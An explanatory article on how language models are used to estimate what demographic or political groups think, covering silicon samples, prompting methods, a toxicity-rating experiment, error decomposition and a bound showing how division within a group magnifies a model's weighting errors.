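# Estimating Group Opinion on Politics and Cultural Values with Language Models

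## Asking a language model what a group of people thinks

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, and people now use them to estimate public opinion. A user might ask, "What percentage of American conservatives support background checks on all gun sales?" The model replies with a single percentage, or with one for each answer from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". This estimate comes from what the model's training text contained about conservatives and guns, not from new interviews, and a survey of conservatives can show how far off it is.

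Most people who ask a model what a group thinks do so because asking humans is slow and expensive. Builders of content filters need to know how different groups would judge thousands of online comments. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting raters from every relevant group for this work, known as annotation, costs a lot and is sometimes impossible when the group is small. Companies want reactions to a product before they launch it. Political campaigns want to try out messages, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Pollsters face falling response rates, and *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) adds that a model could serve candidates and local governments that cannot afford a poll.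 Social scientists use simulated answers to try out a hypothesis or a questionnaire before paying for human respondents.

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the records of real participants in American election surveys into short first-person life stories and had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, answer as each person. They called the result a silicon sample, and judged that it followed the patterns in the human data closely enough for researchers in US politics to explore hypotheses with it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of the American public and 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans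 agree with each other on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought only modest improvement. Research with silicon samples still grew. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) counted 75 preprints between January 2023 and mid-2026 that made substantive use of them.

Companies then began using the method commercially. Simile, which sells simulated consumers, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The pharmacy chain CVS Health had already used 400,000 of these simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Another start-up, Aaru, promotes its predictions as better than human survey data (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*). The polling firm Gallup is testing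 Simile's method, but Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using it for the firm's published population estimates. Pew ran its own test and reached an unfavorable conclusion about synthetic surveys (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

### What the estimate is an estimate of

Amin and colleagues give the target an exact definition. Take an item x (a comment, a policy), a group g, and a randomly chosen member h of that group. Write Y_h(x) for that member's own judgment of the item, on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is the average over the whole group:

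f*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)], with h drawn at random from g.

For a yes/no question, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so f*, usually called the group mean, is the share of the group who would say yes. If 620 of every 1,000 American conservatives would support background checks, f* is 0.62. A question with five possible answers has five such shares, one per answer.

The group mean that a model reports is easy to confuse with the model's own view. Santurkar and colleagues also measured that view, by giving models a survey question without mentioning any group, and called the result the model's default opinion distribution. One OpenAI model of the time put more than 99% of its answer on approval of President Joe Biden. This result is informative about the model's leanings, but it isn't an estimate of how many Americans approved of Biden, because the question didn't ask for one. A model with a strong default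 can in principle still report a group's opinion correctly, just as a committed socialist can know the polling on tax cuts. Whether the default affects the report needs to be tested.

The group mean is also not a prediction about any one person. Argyle and colleagues explicitly declined to say that their method could simulate a specific individual. A model can be right about a group but wrong about its members, because errors about individuals can cancel out. If it labels 100 supporters as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, its percentage is exactly right even though it is wrong about 200 people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which compared simulated and real Americans on 100 questions from each of two large surveys, reports a failure of this general kind in its title. Some companies simulate each real person, often calling the simulation a "digital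 twin". Gallup's trial, for example, starts from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 panel members, but it then pools the simulated people's answers to approximate a random sample, so the output is still a group estimate.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, considers the percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today much less real than the count of ballots for that candidate. Opinion on a policy is more like the percentage, because people may have no settled view until an interviewer reads them a question, and a different wording can draw a different answer. A group mean is therefore specific to the wording of the question and the date it was asked, and a model's estimate is best read as a forecast of what a good survey with that wording would find.

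Researchers can learn about a group mean from people in two ways. In direct annotation, members of the group give their own judgment, and the researcher averages the answers. In perspective-taking, someone estimates how the group would judge the item. The toxicity study by Amin and colleagues used both. Direct annotators answered "Do you find this comment toxic?", while perspective-takers estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find it toxic. No one did both tasks, and perspective-takers never saw the direct answers. A woman who estimates what women think is still perspective-taking, since she knows her own reaction but has to guess other women's.

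A language model belongs to no demographic group, so it can only do perspective-taking. Even when the prompt tells it to reply in the first person as a 60-year-old Baptist from Ohio, its reply is a guess about what such a person would say, though it has the form of a direct annotation.

### Three ways of asking

A synthetic respondent is a model told to answer a survey as a described person. Gong and colleagues tested a version in which the prompt tells the model to represent one individual picked at random from a group, such as conservative white men in the United States, write a one-sentence justification, and then choose a point on the answer scale. They repeated each request twenty times and tallied the choices, making 33,600 queries across 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups.

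Argyle and colleagues used much richer descriptions, and had a statistical reason for taking them from real survey participants. The people who write on the internet are not a representative cross-section of voters, so a model's unprompted output will over-represent some kinds of people. Suppose V is a vote and B a background. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

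The model is used only to estimate P(V | B), how people with a given background vote, while P(B), how common each background is, comes from the survey. Combining the two corrects for a wrong mix of backgrounds, provided the model is right about how people of each background vote.

Synthetic respondents tend to be too alike. If 62% of conservatives support a policy, "support" is the most likely answer for a conservative when nothing else is known about them. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore produce twenty supporters out of twenty, overestimating support by 38 points even though it is right about the typical conservative. Gong and colleagues saw many cases where all twenty answers were identical. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the same problem across 964 survey questions. When the model picked one option per simulated person, the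 totals mainly reflected the majority view, and describing people by a single trait, such as gender, made this worse. The problem persists in newer models. Lam and colleagues simulated Singaporean respondents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that the averages were moderately faithful but the spread of opinion was still too small.

Another method needs only one query and reads the probability that the model gives each answer option. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Santurkar and colleagues wrote out a multiple-choice question with lettered answers, with or without a line of text describing a group. They recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, set aside the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" 0.15, with the remainder on refusal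 and other words, the estimate is 75% for A and 25% for B. The user needs access to the model's internal probabilities to use this method.

These numbers don't necessarily reflect what people think. A next-token probability describes what the model is likely to write, and training a model to be a decisive assistant can put nearly all the probability on one letter. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model exactly how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the bias in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the percentages in words. The model had the information it needed, so the error came from using next-token probabilities to measure it.

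The third method is to ask a distribution question, in which the model states what share of a group would choose each answer. Gong and colleagues had the model return a list of numbers that sum to 100. The percentage question in the toxicity study is a distribution question that requires only one number. This is the most direct form of perspective-taking among the three methods, because the prompt asks for the quantity the researcher wants.

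Asking the model directly for percentages tends to work best. Meister and colleagues scored estimates by total variation, the smallest fraction of answers that would have to move to a different option for the estimated and true shares to match. On survey questions and book preferences, GPT-4 averaged 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out thirty sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the options. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, better than the raw probabilities. Flattening those probabilities with a standard correction reduced the error to 0.273, which suggests that overconfidence was the main problem. Gong and colleagues, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, found that asking directly for percentages came closer to the human answers than synthetic respondents did in 1,299 of 1,680 combinations of question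 and group.

Synthetic respondents still did better in some cases where a group was nearly unanimous, because their tendency to repeat the majority answer does no harm there. A researcher can also ask them follow-up questions, or show them an advertisement and ask again. But if the researcher only wants a percentage, there seems to be little reason to simulate people one at a time. A poor result from one method also does not show that a model would do poorly with another, and much of the early pessimism about models and public opinion came from studies that read option probabilities.

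### Two tasks that involve political orientation

"Estimating political orientation" can refer to two tasks. In one, the orientation defines the group, and the model estimates what its members think, for example what share of conservatives support background checks. In the other, the model estimates the orientation itself, by taking a speech or a politician's name and predicting where people would place that speech or politician on a scale from left to right.

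In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models where a tweet or a sentence stands on a policy or ideological scale. They averaged the replies to position US senators, British party manifestos, and European Union policy speeches in ten languages. The resulting positions were generally more accurate than those from classifiers trained on large amounts of labelled data.

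For placement, x in the notation above is a text or a politician, and Y_h(x) is the position that person h would give it. The group g still matters, though it is easy to leave out. Political scientists and ordinary voters may place the same senator differently, and so may Democrats and Republicans, so the group mean is defined only once we specify whose placements count. Success at placement is weak evidence that a model can estimate a group's opinions. A speech's vocabulary and the policies it praises give many cues to its position, but the phrase "American conservatives" gives no cue to how many of them would accept a given gun law.

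### Contested, multi-dimensional and normative judgments

Amin and colleagues found that models estimated toxicity judgments more accurately than human annotators did, but warned that this may not hold where perspectives are more contested, multi-dimensional or normative.

A judgment is contested when disagreement is large and falls between identifiable camps. Abortion is the standard American example, and Santurkar and colleagues use it to illustrate that a model cannot match Democrats and Republicans at once. An even split alone does not make a judgment contested. If half of all women call a comment toxic, and the split is about the same among young and old, left and right, the judgment is not contested. A law is contested if 90% of one party and 10% of an equally large rival party support it. The group mean is 0.5 in both cases, but for the law it depends on the relative sizes of the parties,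 which an estimator can get wrong.

No single scale captures a multi-dimensional judgment such as an attitude to immigration. The World Values Survey, a long-running study that asks people in many countries the same questions, covers eight effects of immigration, including crime and unemployment. Someone who believes that immigrants take jobs but don't raise crime could get the same score on a single "for or against" scale as someone who believes the reverse. Lam and colleagues point out that a silicon sample could therefore reproduce the average on every item and still combine the items in ways that no human population does.

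A normative judgment is about what ought to be. Respondents to the same survey rate how justifiable each of a list of behaviours is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Each rating is a normative judgment, but the average rating among Singaporeans is a fact about Singaporeans, and an estimator who finds it appalling should still report it.

A question about abortion can have all of these properties, because abortion divides the parties, people hold separate views on whether it is moral and whether it should be legal, and both are views about what ought to be.

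Toxicity ratings also depend on values, because calling a comment toxic is partly a way of condemning it, and groups differ in what they condemn. But the task in the toxicity study was compact. It asked one question about each of 120 online comments, all short enough to show the rater in full, and used at least 50 direct annotators from the relevant group to establish the group mean. A question about gun laws or whether divorce is justifiable provides much less information, so the model has to rely more on what it has learned about the group.

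## Why a model can estimate toxicity judgments better than human annotators

People who estimate what share of women would call a comment toxic go by the women they know, so their guesses differ. A model gives nearly the same answer every time. Amin and colleagues base their explanation of the model's advantage on this difference. An estimate can be wrong because of a consistent error in one direction or because of random variation, and a single person's estimate tends to have both problems.

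### The parts of an error

Suppose 60% of women would call a certain comment toxic, so that the group mean f* is 0.60. Amin and colleagues write an estimate of it, f̂, as

f̂ = f* + b_repr + b_proc + ε

Here b_repr is representation bias, which comes from a wrong picture of who belongs to the group and what they think. A woman whose friends are mostly gamers used to rough language may picture a group in which only 50% would object, which is 10 points too low. Processing bias, b_proc, arises when she turns this picture into a number. Her own tolerance for swearing may lower her answer by another 8 points. The remaining term, ε, is noise from things like tiredness or rounding, and it averages to zero. If it adds 3 points this time, she answers 45%.

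In a model, representation bias comes from training text that covers some women's opinions better than others'. Processing bias can come from later training that makes the model cautious about offensive language, or from the wording of the prompt. Noise is the randomness in how the model picks words. An experiment shows only the total error, so the split into two biases is a way to think about causes. Amin and colleagues did not measure the parts separately.

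### What averaging removes

Researchers usually average several annotators' estimates, which reduces some kinds of error but not others. The bias μ is the average error across all the annotators a researcher might have picked. Each estimate is f* + μ + r, where r is that annotator's own deviation. The deviations have mean zero and variance V, and any two annotators' deviations have correlation γ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

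When a researcher averages k estimates, μ stays as it is and the deviations partly cancel. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows, because it comes from each annotator's individual quirks, which average out in a large enough crowd. The middle term, γV, comes from deviations that annotators share, for instance because they belong to the same social circles and read the same websites. The first term is the error that the whole pool of annotators makes on average.

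In an invented example, people have a bias of −10 points, a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.1. The model has a larger bias, +14 points, but a variance of only 0.001 and no correlation between runs.

| Estimates averaged | MSE, people | MSE, model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| No limit | 0.015 | 0.020 |

One person's estimate is typically off by about 24 points and the model's by 14, even though the model is more biased. With ten estimates each, they are equally accurate, and with more than ten, people are more accurate. Amin and colleagues therefore expected models to have their largest advantage in projects that can afford only one or a few annotators per comment, which is common.

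The same formula covers direct annotation. Women's own answers have no bias, because the average of all women's answers is f* by definition, and their errors are uncorrelated if the researcher recruits at random. But the variance of a yes/no answer is f*(1 − f*), or 0.24 in the example. One woman's answer is a poor estimate of the group mean, because she can only answer 1 (yes) or 0 (no) when the truth is 0.60, which is a miss of 40 or 60 points. The mean squared error of the average of k answers is 0.24/k. This falls towards zero as k grows, so a large enough sample of direct answers is more accurate than any biased estimator.

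### Two biases that point the same way

The woman in the example was 10 points too low because of her friends and 8 points too low because of her own standards. Squared separately, these biases come to 0.0100 + 0.0064 = 0.0164. Together they make an error of 18 points, which squares to 0.0324, almost twice as much. In general,

(μ_repr + μ_proc)² = μ_repr² + μ_proc² + 2 μ_repr μ_proc

Amin and colleagues call the last term coupling. It is positive when both biases have the same sign, which they argue is often the case in people because they tend to befriend others like themselves. A person's friends are then both an unrepresentative sample of the group and the source of the standards that person judges by. Their example is men estimating how women see harassment. These men may underestimate how many women are sensitive to it and may also start from their own higher threshold for calling something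 harassment, both of which lower their estimate.

A model's information about the group comes mostly from its original training text, while the way it answers comes mostly from later training and the prompt. Amin and colleagues see no reason why errors from such different sources should share a direction. If one bias is −10 points and the other +8, the total is only −2. This is plausible, but it is an argument about how models are built, and both errors could still have the same direction for a particular group and topic.

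### The toxicity experiment

The comments and most of the human answers came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). That study used 120 comments from a collection of social media posts, half aimed at women and half at men. Equal numbers came from the lowest, middle and top third of the collection by predicted toxicity. American workers on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each rated 24 comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". The group mean for a comment is the share of women, or of men, who chose one of the two toxic ratings. On average, about 55 women and 54 men rated each comment, and a separate set of 258 people estimated those shares. Amin and colleagues then recruited 97 non-binary people, who provided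 about 15 direct ratings and 3.5 estimates per comment.

The models received the same definitions of toxic language as the people, followed by the comment and the percentage question. In the main comparison, the prompt contained no human ratings.

For all three groups, one answer from a GPT model had a lower mean squared error than one person's estimate. The models' estimates were less biased and varied far less. People tended to underestimate how many in the group would object, while some models overestimated that number, perhaps because their safety training makes them cautious.

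People are also poor at estimating a group's toxicity ratings, though. When all annotators cost the same, Duan and colleagues found that averaging people's estimates of the group was less accurate than averaging the same number of direct ratings, at every budget they tried. The estimates varied less than direct ratings but were heavily biased towards the middle, too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. Asking outsiders to estimate women's and men's reactions side by side reduced the bias. The human estimates in the newer study seem to come from the simpler question about one group at a time, so a better question might have reduced the model's advantage.

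For women's judgments of toxicity, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. A project that pays for three ratings per comment, as many do, could have matched their accuracy with one query. But for a comment that 63% of a group would call toxic, an average of three to five ratings is typically off by 22 to 28 percentage points. The error is smaller for comments on which nearly everyone agrees, and the set included many mild and many extreme comments. "Better than human annotators" therefore means better than the handful of annotators that a typical project employs. A poll of a few hundred women would be far more accurate than any of these models.

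People estimated their own gender's toxicity judgments more accurately than the other's. Error rose sharply when women estimated men's judgments, and less when men estimated women's. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that belongs to neither group, had fairly stable error across the two. Amin and colleagues take the human pattern as support for coupling. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that women know less about what men find toxic, and total error can't distinguish between the two explanations.

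### Changing the model, the prompt or the mixture

Amin and colleagues tried models from several families, starting at 1 billion parameters, and some did worse than human perspective-takers. Larger models were generally better, but a mid-sized model from one family could beat a larger one from another. Almost all of the difference between models came from bias, because every model's variance was small. The finding that models beat people at this task therefore applies to particular models, and a user who picks another one needs to check its accuracy.

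Changing the prompt also affected the error mainly by changing the bias. The simplest prompt contained only the question. Fuller prompts added definitions of toxic language, then definitions of the five levels, and finally three example comments with their true percentages. For GPT-OSS-120B, the fuller prompts lowered the error, in part by moving the bias towards zero, and a change of prompt could turn an overestimate into an underestimate. For GPT-5.1, a stronger model, the three examples made the estimates worse. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't reliably help either, and sometimes made the estimates considerably worse. Without some human ratings for comparison, it's hard to see how a user would know which prompt to trust.

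According to the formula, averaging models whose errors differ should also reduce error. Averaging similar-sized models from different families consistently did so, but only slightly, and the mixture was often still worse than the best single model in it. Making one model's answers more random helped even less, because there was little variance to average away.

Other work suggests why mixing gains so little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items in which they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An error was any label that differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth is

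k / [1 + (k − 1)γ]

which for nine models comes to 2.2, and no number of additional models with that correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Part of this shared error is what Amin and colleagues would count as bias, a mistake that every model makes on the same item, but averaging removes neither kind.

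Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the spread of votes in a panel of 32 models with the spread of human labels. On three sets of language-inference items, the panel's squared error equalled that of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels. On 1,000 news comments rated for toxicity, another panel's errors were about as varied as those of 2.8 independent human raters, though this figure does not measure how large the errors were. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison with the three to five ratings in the toxicity experiment. Still, one model asked for a percentage did about as well, measured in human ratings, as 32 models that each cast a vote, which suggests that asking for the quantity one wants matters more than asking many models.

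### How well the experiment measured the truth

The group means in the experiment come from samples, so they have sampling error. If n people rate a comment and f* is the share of the whole group who would call it toxic, the standard error of the measured share is √[f*(1 − f*)/n]. This is roughly the typical gap between the sample's share and the whole group's. At 63%, the average share among non-binary raters, the standard error is about 12 points with 15 raters and about 6.5 points with 55. If a model estimates 73% for a comment and the measured share among non-binary raters is 63%, nobody can tell from that one comment whether the model was wrong.

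This noise does not explain the models' lead over human perspective-takers, because it adds the same amount to the measured error of both. It slightly disadvantages the models in the comparison with direct ratings, because the researchers drew their small samples of direct ratings from the same pool that defined the truth, so the samples share its noise. Correcting for this would raise the figure of "three to five" women's ratings to roughly 3.2 to 5.6.

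The evidence that people's errors are correlated is weaker. The human crowd's error fell and then levelled off as the crowd grew, which Amin and colleagues attribute to shared error that averaging can't remove. But they simulated crowds of up to ten by drawing repeatedly from the estimates they had, about eight per comment for women and about eight for men. Such draws can only converge on the average of those eight, so the error would have levelled off even if people's errors were independent.

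The reported bias is an average over all comments, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. An estimator that is 20 points too high on half the comments and 20 too low on the rest has a reported bias of zero, although its mean squared error is at least 0.04. Duan and colleagues found this pattern in people, who guessed too high on harmless comments and too low on toxic ones. Mean squared error is a sounder basis for comparison than bias because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

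Models can also make errors of this kind, tied to features of a comment that have little to do with toxicity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd raters had already judged. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with four or more. Individual crowd raters flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. All seven language models in the study had this fault to some degree. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels made conversations look more toxic the longer they went on, while the crowd's labels showed toxicity declining slightly. Yue and Vance asked models for their own label, not a group's percentage, so the fault may be smaller when a model estimates how a group would judge a comment. But repeated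 queries would reproduce the error, and a good average score can hide it.

Two features of the task probably made it easier for models. The direct raters were told that a comment counts as toxic if it contains an insult, a threat, obscenity or certain other things, so the comment's wording largely determined their answers. The raters were also all Prolific workers, so the experiment shows how well a model predicts what American women on Prolific say under these instructions, which may differ from what American women in general would say.

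### Knowing the comment and knowing the group

An estimator could do well in this experiment without any information about women or men, by judging how nasty a comment is and giving every group the same sensible percentage. Amin and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the men's share from the women's share for each comment and checking whether the estimates differed in the same way. An estimator that ignores the group would score zero on this test.

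The models' lead disappeared on this test. The correlation between estimated and real differences was 0.27 for people estimating their own group and 0.35 for people estimating the other one. The best model, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, reached 0.34. None of the models differed significantly from people estimating their own group. For differences between men and non-binary people, human perspective-takers did significantly better than several models. All of these correlations are low partly because the real differences are hard to measure. When two groups of 55 raters each have shares near 63%, the gap between the shares has a standard error of about 9 points. Even so, the models' advantage seems to come mostly from reading the comment well and answering consistently, and much less from knowing how one group differs from another.

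Gender may also be an easy case, because a model that gives the same estimate for women and men loses little accuracy if they mostly agree. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built the POPQUORN dataset from the ratings of a sample of Americans matched to the population by sex, age and race. Black participants tended to rate the same comment as more offensive than other racial groups did, but women's and men's offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly.

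Several studies have measured whose ratings a model matches when the prompt mentions no group. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, ran nine models on POPQUORN and found most of them closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters on both offensiveness and politeness. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, tested whether such patterns hold across five datasets of offensive or hateful language, with about 220,000 labels in total. They report that the only pattern to hold in all five was that models matched White raters better than Black raters. Other gaps disappeared or reversed from one dataset to the next. For example, the models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth.

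*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It compared three models with individual raters in four datasets and found no consistent lean towards any group by gender, race or education. The largest difference was about five percentage points from an even chance of agreeing with either group. Disagreement among the human raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a given rater.

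The two 2025 comparisons even reached conflicting results on a dataset they share. In NLPositionality, a collection of ratings from volunteers in many countries, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those of White raters and 0.41 with those of Black raters, whereas Brown and colleagues found that models agreed less often with White raters than with everyone else. Differences in method could explain much of this. Brown and colleagues put all non-White raters into one category and counted exact matches with individuals. Alipour and colleagues correlated the model's ratings with each group's average, and a small group's average is noisy, which lowers the correlation. Black raters make up about 13% of POPQUORN. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used a version of POPQUORN's offensiveness data with three ratings per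 comment, so a comment often has only one Black rater or none.

Noise can't be the whole explanation. Alipour and colleagues also analysed individual labels, where group size does not have this effect, and accounted for how hard each comment was to rate, how easily each rater took offence and how much raters from the same group agreed. These factors explained far more than demographics did, but the odds of a model matching a rater's label were still about 11% lower for Black raters than for White raters. The gap between White and Black raters is therefore probably real, though smaller than the raw correlations suggest, and there seems to be no dependable evidence of a general lean by gender. The gaps may be wider outside the United States. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that four small open models all diverged from raters in sub-Saharan Africa.

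These results concern a model's own ratings, and a model might still be able to predict that a group would rate the comments differently. Studies that named the group in the prompt have had mixed results. When Sun and colleagues asked how offensive "a Black person" would find a comment, GPT-3.5 improved and GPT-4 did not, and both got worse on politeness. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding further attributes to the description can also reduce agreement with human raters. But both studies asked for a single rating, as if the group had one opinion, whereas Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage. They also asked models for percentages for racial groups, using a separate dataset of chatbot conversations, and error was generally higher for the less common groups. That dataset doesn't include people's estimates of each group's judgments, so it cannot show whether people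 would have done better.

### The limit that the researchers set

Amin and colleagues confine their claim to toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, where many people have rated each item and the average judgment is well defined. They say it may fail for political orientation, aesthetic preference and cultural values, none of which they tested. They worry about representation bias, which "long-tail distributions in training data" may amplify. In such data, many of the relevant groups and opinions appear only rarely. Misjudging the make-up of a group could also do more damage when the group is divided. Representation bias contributes to μ² in the error formula, a term that more queries to the same model do not reduce, so a consistent model would repeat the same error. Amin and colleagues advise against applying the result to any of these domains without first validating it there.

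## How division within a group magnifies a model's error

A model can overcount some members of a group and undercount others, yet still estimate the group mean well, as long as the two sets of people have similar opinions. Suppose a group has two equal halves, and a model implicitly gives the first half 70% of the weight and the second half 30%. If 70% of people in the first half and 60% in the second would call a certain comment toxic, the true group mean is 65%. The model's estimate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 67%, or 2 points too high.

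If 90% of the first half and 10% of the second half support a policy, the true group mean is 50%. With the same weights, the model's estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, which is 16 points too high. The weights are no less accurate than in the previous example, but the error is eight times as large because the gap between the halves is 80 points instead of 10.

### The bound and its proof

Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this in an appendix. Divide the group into subcommunities, and let w_c be the true share of subcommunity c and f_c its average view. The group mean is then f* = Σ w_c f_c. An estimator implicitly uses shares q_c, which also add up to 1. If the estimator knows every subcommunity's view, its representation bias is

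b = Σ q_c f_c − Σ w_c f_c = Σ (q_c − w_c) f_c

The bound on this error has two ingredients. One is within-group division, the average squared distance between the subcommunities' views and the group mean:

V_hetero = Σ w_c (f_c − f*)²

The other is misweighting, measured by the chi-squared divergence between the estimator's shares and the true ones:

χ² = Σ (q_c − w_c)² / w_c

Because of the division by w_c, an error of a given size counts for more in a small subcommunity. The bound is

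b² ≤ V_hetero × χ²

The proof starts from the fact that the differences q_c − w_c add up to zero, since both sets of shares add up to 1. Subtracting f* from every f_c therefore leaves b unchanged:

b = Σ (q_c − w_c)(f_c − f*)

Next, divide the first factor of each term by √w_c and multiply the second by it:

b = Σ [(q_c − w_c)/√w_c] × [√w_c (f_c − f*)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Here these sums are χ² and V_hetero, respectively, which completes the proof.

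In the example, χ² is 0.2²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 0.16 for both questions. Each half lies 5 points from the group mean on the comment and 40 points on the policy, so V_hetero is 0.0025 for the comment and 0.16 for the policy. Multiplying each by χ² gives 0.0004 and 0.0256. Their square roots are 0.02 and 0.16, which are exactly the errors of 2 and 16 points.

The match is exact because there are only two subcommunities. If an estimator gives the first one δ too much weight, it must give the second one δ too little. Then b = δ(f₁ − f₂), V_hetero = w₁w₂(f₁ − f₂)² and χ² = δ²/(w₁w₂), so V_hetero × χ² always equals b². With three or more subcommunities, the error can be smaller than the bound. For example, suppose a group is divided into equal thirds, in which 90%, 90% and 10% support a policy. A model that treats the first third as half of the group and the second as a sixth makes no error, because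 support is the same in both, even though the bound is about 15 points.

### Where the bound does not apply

The bound assumes that the model knows what each subcommunity thinks. If it believes that subcommunity c has the view f̂_c, its error gains a second term:

Σ (q_c − w_c) f_c + Σ q_c (f̂_c − f_c)

Suppose the model exaggerates the difference between the halves, predicting that 75% of one and 55% of the other would call the comment toxic. With equal weights, the two exaggerations would cancel and the estimate would still be 65%. With 70/30 weights, the estimate would be 69%, so the error would double.

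Models do exaggerate in this way, at least when they play individual people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three models answer American surveys as individuals described to them. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while opinion within each party usually varied too little. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three, exaggerated the gap most on the one survey they all answered. The experiment did not use distribution questions, which may produce less exaggeration.

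The bound also fails if the model includes a subcommunity that doesn't exist, because the true share w_c is then zero and χ² is infinite. Amin and colleagues consider this a risk for language models in particular, because a stereotype in the training text may describe people who don't exist. The actual error can still be modest. If a model has the two halves in the right proportion but gives 10% of the total weight to an imaginary faction that always answers no, it estimates 58.5% for the comment and 45% for the policy, which are 6.5 and 5 points too low. Agreement among the real members therefore does not prevent this error.

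Processing bias also lies outside the bound, and it too may depend on how opinion is spread. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and found that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, improved estimates where most people gave the same answer and worsened them where answers were spread over several options. They attribute the harm to tuned models' tendency to concentrate their estimates on too few options. However, answers can be widely spread even when subcommunities don't differ from each other. If every subcommunity splits the same way, V_hetero is zero and misweighting adds no error.

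Nobody can read a model's implicit shares directly, and Amin and colleagues did not measure V_hetero or χ² in their experiments. The bound therefore explains how division can magnify an error, but it can't predict the size of a particular model's error.

### Comparing the model with people

An error of 16 points should be compared with the error a person would make. A person who estimates the group's view also gives its parts the wrong weights, and the same bound applies. Someone whose acquaintances in the group come 90% from the first half would estimate 69% for the comment and 82% for the policy. Both errors are twice the model's, so division alone does not make the model less accurate than this person. Amin and colleagues list internally varied groups among the cases that favour models, because each person knows only a part of such a group.

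A crowd of estimators can do much better on the policy. If half of them come from each side and all overcount their own side equally, their estimates of 82% and 18% average to 50%. Averaging twenty answers from the same model would still give about 66%.

Direct annotation has a further advantage, because misweighting plays no part in a random sample. Setting the expected squared error of n random yes/no answers, f*(1 − f*)/n, equal to the model's squared error and solving for n gives the number of respondents that the estimate is worth:

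n = f*(1 − f*) / b²

| | Toxic comment | Divisive policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True group mean | 65% | 50% |
| Model's estimate | 67% | 66% |
| V_hetero | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Squared error of the model | 0.0004 | 0.0256 |
| Expected squared error of one respondent | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| Worth in respondents | about 570 | about 10 |

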